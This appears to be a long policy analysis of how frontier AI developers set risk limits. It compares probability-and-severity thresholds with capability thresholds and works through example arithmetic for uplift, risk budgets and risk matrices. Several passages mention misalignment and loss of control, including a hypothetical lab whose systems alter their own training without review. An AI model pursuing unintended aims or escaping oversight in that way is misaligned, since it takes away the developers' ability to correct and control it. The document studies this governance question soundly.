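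A score like this is much less suitable for deciding whether to release a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe. Multiplying such ranks does not give a probability or an expected number of deaths, and the score becomes a limit only if the company names a value at which it would stop. Stelling and colleagues called NVIDIA's scoring sophisticated but saw no connection between it and any risk model (a chain of steps from a hazard to a harm). They saw a similar gap at Cohere, which rates harms in general but not the paths that lead to them.

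NVIDIA and Cohere may be more willing to rate likelihood because of the kinds of harm they consider. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that both companies emphasise domain-specific risks and don't focus solely on catastrophes. It is easier to rate the likelihood of harms that happen regularly. Cohere's framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that act autonomously or copy themselves, because the company considers studies of their likelihood too immature.

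Meta now does the opposite. A model can reach "critical", the highest of Meta's three risk levels, if it introduces catastrophic risks that Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment and whose likelihood or severity Meta "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". This approach seems better suited to catastrophes, since an unknown probability may turn out to be high.

### What changed in 2026

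New laws in California and the EU led several developers to revise their frameworks or write additional ones. The new documents refer to probability much more often. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet both sets of requirements. The company says it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI (2026) also says it estimates the probability and severity of each risk. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers risk models that account for a scenario's severity and likelihood.

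This is a real change from the frameworks that SaferAI scored, at least on paper. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is the hardest part of applying a risk threshold, and a company that has done it would only have to compare its estimate with a limit. But none of the three companies' frameworks includes one.

OpenAI now also uses two definitions of severity. Its new framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. This definition follows California law, and its figure of 50 deaths is far lower than the "thousands" of people in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. xAI has moved away from figures. In December 2025, xAI (2025) referred to catastrophic risk as defined in California law,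 and by June 2026 its framework had no figure for deaths or damage.

Without a limit on probability, companies need some other way to decide whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by capability. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then considers test results, safeguards and other evidence, adds a safety margin and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment". It won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it doesn't specify those levels. OpenAI says it has treated a model as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

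xAI's framework took effect a month after OpenAI published its own, and describes the decision in almost the same words. Both companies say that their consideration of residual risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm", and both say they review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI lists tiers for three of its four categories. xAI doesn't list any, so a reader can't tell what it would be reviewing. xAI also says it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, with a margin of security, but doesn't give the criteria. And although it says it estimates probabilities, it admits that those of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict directly.

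Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit decision rule of the five, but its key step is circular. Under the framework, the risk from a model is acceptable if the model hasn't reached any of the listed capability levels. If a model has reached a level at which people could misuse it, the risk is acceptable if, among other things, Google DeepMind judges that safeguards have reduced it "to an acceptable level". The company says it would consider factors such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often related incidents have happened. It would also consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because releasing its own model would then add little risk. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

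Google DeepMind now has a rule for accepting misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Stelling and colleagues had criticised the company for exempting this risk from explicit acceptance criteria. Under the new rule, a model can be acceptable if it is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies needed to cause significant harm. This comes close to a verbal risk threshold, but it limits the likelihood that the model has a dangerous tendency rather than the likelihood that harm results.

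Meta has changed both its test for dangerous models and its rules for handling them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the original levels, under which Meta would not release a "high" risk model and would stop developing a "critical" one. Since April 2026, Meta may develop or deploy such models if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", meaning that the model could not "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios that lead to a catastrophe. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, which is harder to satisfy. More models should therefore count as dangerous now, but Meta no longer has to hold them back if it finds its safeguards sufficient. Meta also publishes numerical "risk acceptance criteria", but these are scores on safety tests, not limits on harm.

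Microsoft rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. It says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. Senior executives may approve a release if safeguards have brought the rating down to low or medium and the model's marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk. Microsoft says it is still researching its acceptance criteria for loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

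The table compares these five frameworks with the Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored. Anthropic replaced that policy with a new version in February 2026.

| Developer | Severity defined | Likelihood defined | What decides release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Estimates probability, gives no accepted level | Capability tier, safeguards and "holistic judgment" |
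| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | Estimates probability, gives no accepted level | Unspecified acceptance criteria and overall judgement |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Significant" and "severe" harm | No accepted level | Capability level, then a judgement that safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Meta, April 2026 | Described outcomes, such as "large-scale casualties" | No accepted level | Whether the model, with safeguards, could still "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe |
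| Microsoft, February 2026 | Threats to national security or large-scale public safety | Considers likelihood in risk models, gives no accepted level | A low or medium capability rating after safeguards, and benefits that outweigh the remaining risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | "Catastrophic harm" | Attackers "highly unlikely" to get consistent help | Whether safeguards meet the standard for the model's capability level |

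A framework that discusses probability and severity is weak evidence that the company manages risk well. Weeks after xAI's new framework took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The index covers many aspects of safety besides the frameworks, so xAI's grade doesn't specifically measure how it sets limits.

### What readers can infer from words like "low"

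When companies don't give a probability, they often give a verbal rating. Anthropic, for example, rated misalignment risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. If it used the same scale both times, readers can infer that Anthropic thought the risk had risen, which gives outsiders a reason to ask what changed.

Readers can't tell from the words alone how much the risk rose. Suppose the harm is an event that kills 1,000 people. In ordinary English, "very low" and "low" could mean yearly chances of 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, in which case expected deaths rose from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. They could also mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, in which case expected deaths rose from 1 to 50 a year. The FAA avoids this ambiguity by attaching a number to "extremely improbable". An AI developer could do the same by publishing a range of probabilities for each word and stating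 the event and period those probabilities cover.

It also isn't always clear what a risk rating measures. "Low risk" could mean that harm is unlikely, that it would be mild, or that the combination of likelihood and severity is small. The risk levels in Microsoft's framework mainly describe what a model can do. A model is a "medium" risk for weapons if it gives some help to an expert who wants to develop a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. It is a "medium" risk for cyberattacks if it partly automates tasks that help a low-skilled person carry out simple scams such as phishing. Microsoft gives the two models the same rating and allows their release on the same terms, but the definitions don't imply that they would cause similar amounts of harm. Comparing Microsoft's "low" with Anthropic's would make even less sense.

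A rating also doesn't show what level of risk the company would refuse to accept. Anthropic released both Claude models, so it evidently found a "low" misalignment risk acceptable for Opus 5.5, but readers can't tell from this whether it would also have released a model it rated "moderate". If the rating rises again with a later model, Anthropic could decide then whether the new level is acceptable, whereas with a risk threshold it would have decided in advance.

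## The case for stating AI limits as likelihood and severity

Advocates of numerical limits argue that a company with no published risk tolerance still acts on one. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a forum post from SaferAI, illustrates this with a conversation its staff have often had. One person thinks a company's safeguards are too weak because they leave an attack that kills over a million people quite likely. The other puts the chance at about 5% and, when pressed, calls that acceptable because nobody can get it much lower and holding AI back would be at least as risky.

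Tests of the model can help these two people agree on how likely the attack is, but not on whether 5% is too high. If a company doesn't publish both its estimate of the likelihood and the likelihood it would accept, outsiders have nothing specific to dispute. SaferAI suspects that some developers already discuss such probabilities internally and keep them private because numbers seem unserious, though it gives no evidence.

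### What a number would add

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the fullest list of arguments for risk thresholds in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their main argument is that a risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas compute and capability are only proxies for it.

A common unit also lets a company compare different kinds of danger. "Meaningful help to a novice bioterrorist" and "automated attacks on well-defended networks" have no shared scale, so a company could accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths from one and a 1 in a million chance of the same toll from the other without noticing the difference. Halving the larger risk would prevent 500 times as many deaths, on average, as eliminating the smaller one. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could learn this from risk estimates alone. A limit also requires the company to change its decision when an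 estimate exceeds it.

Setting the limit in advance also prevents a company from adjusting its standards to fit the result. A company that has just paid to train a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, whatever the estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a preset limit increases the temptation to produce a low estimate instead.

A limit on harm also lets companies choose their own safeguards, so they can look for cheaper or more effective ones, and the rule doesn't go out of date when the technology changes. SaferAI expects this to make regulators' jobs easier, but it mainly makes the rule easier to write. Koessler and colleagues point out that to enforce it, regulators would have to check companies' estimates case by case and might have to make their own.

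Finally, a numerical limit makes it easy to see when a company has loosened it. If a company moves its limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, everyone can see that it now accepts ten times the risk. Changes to verbal rules are harder to interpret. Meta's 2026 framework, for instance, is stricter than its predecessor in some ways and looser in others, so readers can't tell whether Meta now accepts more risk or less. But numerical limits can be compared this way only if the company keeps estimating risk by the same method, since it could leave the limit alone and switch to a method that produces lower estimates.

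### From a tolerance to a release decision

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a developer could apply such a limit. The developer first states a risk tolerance, preferably as the highest acceptable yearly chance of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead cap the probability of a scenario described in words.

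Nobody can directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster, so the developer then chooses two kinds of measurement. A "key risk indicator" is a sign of danger, usually the model's score on a test of harmful skills, though it can also come from outside the company, such as growing criminal use of language models. A "key control indicator" is a sign of how well safeguards work, such as the number of times a month that users get around them. The developer links the two with a rule that if the risk indicator reaches one value, the control indicator must reach another. If the developer can't achieve that level of control, it has to pause development until it can.

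*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a fictional example. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must protect it from theft at "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

Any two of the tolerance, the danger and the required safeguards determine the third. Suppose the tolerance for a major cyberattack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a model with a certain test score would create a 1 in 100 chance without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove 99% of the risk. If the next model would create a 1 in 20 chance, they must remove 99.8%. If they still removed only 99%, the remaining risk would be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, and the developer would have to stop.

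Campos and colleagues write that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing they can adjust. A strict risk tolerance would therefore often cap how capable a model may be, which helps explain why a company might not want one.

The figures in the if-then rule have to come from a risk model. Campos and colleagues suggest asking specialists, for example, which hacking task an AI model would have to be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Developers could build a test from such tasks, and a model's pass would then be evidence about risk outside the laboratory. The researchers admit that linking tasks to risk in this way is still difficult. They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, partly because pressure to release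 the model is weaker then.

### A risk matrix for AI

Campos and colleagues compare a risk estimate with a limit. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes a method for putting many different scenarios on one scale, adapted from the one nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of a meltdown. Because there is so little data on AI accidents, assessors estimate an order of magnitude rather than an exact probability.

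The researchers define six levels of severity, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Each level is also expressed in money, lost jobs, environmental damage and social disruption, so assessors can rate a financial collapse on the same scale as an epidemic. At the three lowest levels, one death corresponds to $10 million. The published table starts the fourth level at $40 billion, but the same rate would give $400 billion, so this is probably a misprint. The levels get wider towards the top because the researchers think AI harms can cascade through society.

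To estimate likelihood, assessors break a scenario into steps. In its simplest form, the calculation has three factors:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities for a year are 50%, 2% and 5%, their product is 1 in 2,000. At that probability, a scenario that kills between 700 and 40,000 people has a risk level of 4 out of 9 on the matrix. Safeguards that cut the chance of misuse from 2% to 0.2% would lower the product to 1 in 20,000 and the risk level to 3.

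| Chance over the period assessed | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
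| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in 1 trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is much better than a matrix of undefined words, because two teams that disagree about a rating can find the step where they differ. But Cox's criticism of risk matrices still applies. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths and a nearly 1 in 100 chance of nearly 500 million deaths both get a 7, although the second has an expected toll about 1,400 times higher.

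The summary for decision-makers also reports the highest risk level of any scenario, which shows them the worst danger, but it doesn't add scenarios together. If 20 separate scenarios each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 700 people, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 100, yet the summary would show the same risk level of 4 as it would for one scenario. Anyone checking a model against a limit on total risk would have to add the risks separately.

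Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to users of the matrix to decide which level is intolerable, though they suggest that the levels could trigger monitoring, compulsory safeguards or a halt. They warn that assessors may not reproduce each other's results exactly. When they published, the tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing.

### Dividing a limit among developers

Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. No single company can tell from a total what it may do, so somebody has to divide it, much as Britain's aviation regulator divided its limit among 100 failure conditions.

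Suppose a government decides that AI may create at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that kills over 1,000 people. There are 10 developers and four domains of risk: biological attacks, chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Equal division gives 40 shares:

1/1,000 ÷ (10 × 4) = 1/40,000

Each developer may then create at most a 1 in 40,000 chance per year of such an event in each domain. If the number of developers, models or domains grows, the shares must shrink to keep the total risk from rising.

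| Situation | Each share, if the total stays at 1 in 1,000 | Total, if each share stays at 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers, 4 domains | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 developers, 5 domains | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 20 developers, 4 domains | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10 developers with 5 models each, 4 domains, and a separate limit for each model | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 |

A fixed limit for each model is therefore a poor way to control total risk, because a company can add risk just by releasing more models. A limit for each company avoids this, but when a new developer arrives, the existing ones must reduce their risk even though their own models haven't changed, and they can't recall models that people have already downloaded. The government could reserve part of the total for new developers.

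A company doesn't have to divide its risk tolerance equally among different kinds of risk. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a "budget", and a company that wanted to build an excellent programming model could allocate more of it to cyber risk and less to other risks. Koessler and colleagues give a precedent from rocket launches. US regulators had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but operators could now offset a higher risk of one kind with a lower risk of another.

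The division assumes that the 40 risks can be added up. This is safe even if the risks are not independent, because the chance of *at least one* disaster can't be higher than their sum. Suppose all 40 disasters had a single common cause, such as a flaw in a safeguard every company uses. The yearly chance of any disaster would then be 1 in 40,000, well within the limit, but all 40 would happen at once and kill over 40,000 people. A government that wanted to guard against this would need further limits for larger death tolls, like the line on an F-N graph.

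Interactions between models are a more serious problem. An attacker might use one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code. If neither model is enough by itself, each developer could honestly report almost no risk from its own model, even if the two together create a 1 in 500 chance of disaster. Similarly, if any of 10 models would do, each developer can argue that the attack would have happened without its model, and no developer counts the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so. So somebody would also have to estimate the risk from all the models together.

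### The figures proposed so far

Very few people have proposed an actual number for an AI risk threshold. Even Koessler and colleagues leave theirs blank. In their example, the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause "X amount of economic damage" may not rise by more than "Y percentage points". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a UC Berkeley paper, also declines to give definitive likelihoods and cautions that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range of plausible values rather than a clear line.

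In a 2025 interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell takes 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. He concludes from this that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, and that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

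Russell's limit is lenient compared with the F-N lines that regulators use. If a meltdown killed 10,000 people, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many, and even the gentler line would then require a chance of about 1 in 8 trillion. Russell's limit makes extinction only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. His claim about today's systems is less well supported, because it implies a current extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year and the interview gives no basis for that figure. The interview also cites much higher estimates from the heads of Anthropic (25%) and Google (10%), but those are for catastrophic harm from AI in general and have no stated period.

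Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". His own figure would be hard to check with Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix, which has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

The physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT want AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. They named it after the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he approved the first nuclear test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than 1 in 3 million. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", Tegmark says, as quoted in PC Gamer. He also wants several companies to agree on a standard method, because he thinks this would create political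 pressure to act on the results.

This is a call for an estimate. An estimate becomes a risk threshold only when somebody adds a limit. Compton's 1 in 3 million was his estimate for one test, and Tegmark doesn't offer it as a limit for AI. Tegmark's own estimate of the AI risk is 90%, which, if right, would exceed almost any limit.

*Responsible Scaling*, a critique of Anthropic's policy by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the proposal closest to existing regulation. Anthropic sorted its models into "AI safety levels" with increasingly strict safeguards. IAPS tentatively suggests that a model should count as level 4 once its risk exceeds a figure that the company chooses between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year, and as level 3 once its risk exceeds a hundredth of that figure. The hundredfold gap follows the usual one between "maximum" tolerable and "broadly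 acceptable" risk in other fields. These figures apply to risk *before* safeguards, so a company whose model exceeds them must strengthen its safeguards but may still release the model.

The top of the IAPS range is a million times the bottom, so other industries offer little guidance on catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly chance of 1 in a million is acceptable, while the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels require 1 in 100 billion. Some borrowed figures are also old. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum compilation, people still cite absolute limits for US nuclear plants that analysts calculated from death rates in the 1980s.

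| Source | Event | Highest acceptable chance | How the source reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 10% a year | Invented to show the format |
| Campos and colleagues | $500 million in economic damage | 1% a year | Invented to show how indicators work |
| IAPS | Societal risk before safeguards, for level 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion a year | Range of "maximum" tolerances |
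| Russell | Human extinction | Between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion | Scaled from a nuclear meltdown |

The two invented figures are not recommendations. A 10% yearly chance would mean accepting an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure about once a decade. None of the four figures comes from a comparison of AI's costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues think such a comparison may be necessary because AI's benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

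### Naming the harms a limit covers

Some people doubt that a limit on harm makes sense for AI. They argue that frontier models, like electricity, have so many uses that no developer can foresee all the consequences or reasonably be held responsible for them.

Koessler and colleagues reply that courts deal with this problem all the time. The law doesn't hold people responsible for everything they help to cause, and whoever sets a limit can likewise specify which scenarios it covers. They suggest that the best candidates are single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company further down the chain could be held accountable. The limit could include only direct effects, so that it would count deaths in an attack by someone who used the model but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

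The limit also needs to specify a time period and a geographic area. A year would suit companies' planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a one-year limit could miss an attack that a model had already helped to start. The area probably has to be the whole world, because people use these models everywhere.

This reply works well for the catastrophes developers already discuss, but a company could stay within every limit on the list and still cause a disaster nobody had thought of. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers and outside testers to search for new dangers without a fixed list. For example, a model that learned little about biology in training may still help an attacker who gives it a long set of technical documents to read. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to go through a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools one at a time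 and consider what harm each could cause at its highest plausible level.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds now, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable. They would not base a decision on a risk threshold alone, even one with a well-defined scope.

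## The case for deciding by capability thresholds

Developers agree with Koessler and colleagues that, for now, a company should decide mostly by what a model can do. But developers start with the capability rather than an acceptable likelihood of harm, then judge, without using a number, whether their safeguards are good enough.

### The developers' two steps

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step procedure that its members broadly share. A developer first names an ability that could enable extreme harm if a model with that ability were released without extra safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cybersecurity if it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. If a model has such an ability, the developer then judges whether safeguards would make it safe to release the model or train it further.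 This judgement takes into account the model's abilities, how well the safeguards are likely to work and how well society could withstand an attack.

OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", at which it requires safeguards during development, even for models it doesn't plan to release. When it published the framework in April 2025, it hadn't specified those safeguards. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that threshold until it had specified them.

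The Forum thinks this "if-then" structure leads companies to add protections at the right time. A company knows in advance which abilities would require protection, but it doesn't have to pay for protection against abilities that no model has yet. It also doesn't need to wait for an accident. If tests show that a model can now guide an amateur through a laboratory step that amateurs used to fail, the company can act before anyone has tried to build a weapon that way.

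### Why developers don't start from a risk figure

The Forum gives five reasons why developers can't simply copy nuclear power or aviation. One is that a nuclear plant has a clearly defined use, while people use frontier models for almost anything. Developers therefore have to look for dangers much more widely, which makes total risk hard to estimate. But this is also a problem for capability thresholds, because a company tests only for the abilities on its list.

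Another reason is that useful and dangerous capabilities are often closely related. A model that knows enough biology to speed up drug discovery may also help someone make a weapon. This is a good argument against banning a capability outright, but a weaker one against risk thresholds, since a limit on harm would let a company keep the capability as long as its safeguards worked. Koessler and colleagues add that whoever sets the limit can account for the benefits by tolerating more risk from more valuable activities.

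The Forum's other reasons are harder to answer. Developers are preparing for systems more capable than any that exist, so they don't have a record of failures to draw on, as nuclear engineers do. They mostly describe risk in words, and the figures they do have often come from asking experts. Many of the dangers also involve people who intend harm, while aviation is mainly concerned with unintended failures. An attacker who is blocked may look for another way in, whereas repairing one valve doesn't make the others more likely to fail. British nuclear regulators exclude sabotage from their numerical framework for much the same reason.

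These are good reasons not to base a decision on a risk estimate alone. But the second step still depends on an acceptable level of risk, even if the developer doesn't state it.

### Working back from a risk threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al.) proposes that companies derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company would use a risk model to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under the limit. The paper doesn't work through an example, but the arithmetic is simple.

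Suppose that groups attempt a certain kind of biological attack twice a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Without a new model, the yearly chance of a successful attack is about 0.2%. The company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, which allows a total of 0.21% a year, or 0.105% per attempt. The model may therefore make each attempt at most 1.05 times as likely to succeed.

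If groups attempt the attack only once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, the same limit allows a success rate of 0.15%, which is an uplift of 1.5 times. In general:

highest permitted uplift = 1 + permitted increase ÷ (attempts per year × success rate without the model)

| Attempts per year | Success rate without the model | Highest permitted success rate | Highest permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
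| 2 | 0.1% | 0.105% | 1.05 times |
| 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.15% | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.015% | 1.5 times |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 6 times |

The risk threshold and the model are the same in every row, but the improvement that should worry the company ranges from 5% to sixfold, depending only on the assumptions about attackers. The capability threshold is therefore only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it. If the company assumes 0.2 attempts a year and sets its threshold at 1.5 times, but there are really two attempts a year, a model exactly at the threshold adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. That is ten times the limit, and testing the model would not reveal the mistake.

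The company may not be best placed to estimate the number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people want to cause such harm and what those people are capable of.

The model could also change the number of attempts. If it made nobody more competent but encouraged one extra attempt every ten years, attempts would rise from 2 to 2.1 a year, and the expected number of successful attacks would rise by 1 in 10,000. That increase would use up the whole allowance without any uplift, so a threshold based on uplift would not cover it.

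As in Campos and colleagues' method, the limit also determines how strong the safeguards must be. With two attempts a year, a model that doubled the success rate would add 20 times the permitted risk, so the company could release it only if safeguards stopped at least 95% of attackers from getting its help.

Such small differences are hard to measure. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how many succeed. To distinguish 0.105% from 0.1% by normal statistical standards, they would need over 6 million people in each group. In practice, a company would have to study easier intermediate tasks and estimate how success at those tasks affects the chance of a successful attack, which adds uncertainty.

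Koessler and colleagues know that the estimates are weak, so they want risk thresholds to "inform, but not determine" where a company sets its capability thresholds. They think expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards, should also count. A company could even keep a capability threshold that it estimates would exceed its risk limit, if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how much the rows of the table differ, but it also gives companies considerable freedom to set aside estimates they don't like.

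They would also compare risk estimates with the limit directly, in case the capability thresholds were badly chosen or have become outdated. An estimate above the limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. In the example, a rise from 0.2 to 2 attempts a year should lower the permitted uplift from 1.5 times to 1.05 times, but a company that only tested its models would not notice the increase in attempts.

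Even with poor estimates, the calculation can clarify a dispute over whether an uplift is "significant", because the underlying disagreement may be about how many attackers there are, how often they already succeed, or how much added risk is tolerable.

### Numerical thresholds for the speed of AI research

A capability threshold can include a number without being a risk threshold. The clearest examples concern AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in this area if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would then take about four weeks. A model also counts as "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, whether or not the speed-up has happened yet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*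 (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

Neither figure measures the probability that anyone will be harmed. OpenAI is concerned that new capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for its oversight to keep up, and that people could lose control of the system. The likelihood of this depends on much more than speed. Suppose two companies have both doubled their pace of research and so reached the same threshold. One reviews every change its AI systems make and has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a catastrophic loss of control. The other lets its systems alter their own training without review, and its yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

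OpenAI's threshold of five times the old pace, compared with Anthropic's two, also doesn't show that OpenAI tolerates more risk. OpenAI has a second way to reach "Critical" and attached a halt in development to it. A halt at five times the old pace could be stricter than a mild precaution at twice the pace.

The number doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a "generational" improvement or "several months". It also argues that the speed measure reacts too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI had to stop (seven months at five times the normal pace would be enough). The post proposes halting when an independent body finds that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. That would be easier to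 check, but it is still a limit on capability.

Anthropic has already had to decide whether it had reached its own threshold, and it relied on a forecast even though the threshold included a number. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a regulatory filing that it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

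EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on a separate policy for the pace of development, because policies designed to stop the release of dangerous models may not be enough.

### Different dangers and different attackers

Koessler and colleagues criticize capability thresholds because they may allow very different levels of risk for different dangers. This can happen even when the thresholds look identical. Suppose a company uses an uplift of 1.5 times as its threshold for both biological attacks and attacks on power grids, and that a successful attack would kill the same number of people in either case. If there are 0.2 biological attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of success, a model at the threshold adds an average of one successful attack every 10,000 years. If there are 1,000 attempts a year on power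 grids and each has a 0.01% chance of success, it adds one every 20 years. The company would therefore be accepting 500 times as much risk from attacks on power grids as from biological attacks.

Real thresholds are harder to compare because they don't share a unit. OpenAI's "High" and Microsoft's "medium" each cover very different dangers. OpenAI describes the biological and chemical danger as a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks, and the cyber danger as a possible shift in the balance between attackers and defenders.

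The other criticism, that capability thresholds leave out who would use the model, is only partly true. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, specifies attackers with a basic scientific background, funding and up to a year of time, but no specialised expertise. It doesn't specify how many such people exist or how many would want to attack, and these numbers can matter as much as how much the model helps them.

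Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. OpenAI's 2025 criteria for which dangers to track fit this description because they require a plausible path to severe harm but no minimum likelihood. Koessler and colleagues worry that this approach makes thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences. The power-grid example shows that it can also make them too lenient if there are many attackers.

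Developers can fairly reply that these factors belong in the second step, when they consider safeguards and society's resilience. This works only if the first threshold is low enough for dangerous models to reach that step.

### A trigger that companies can act on now

The best reply to both criticisms is that a company can test a model's capabilities now, whereas specialists might argue for years about how many people would use it to attack a power grid. The Frontier Model Forum therefore thinks capability thresholds can inform decisions about a model's safety even while risk estimates remain uncertain.

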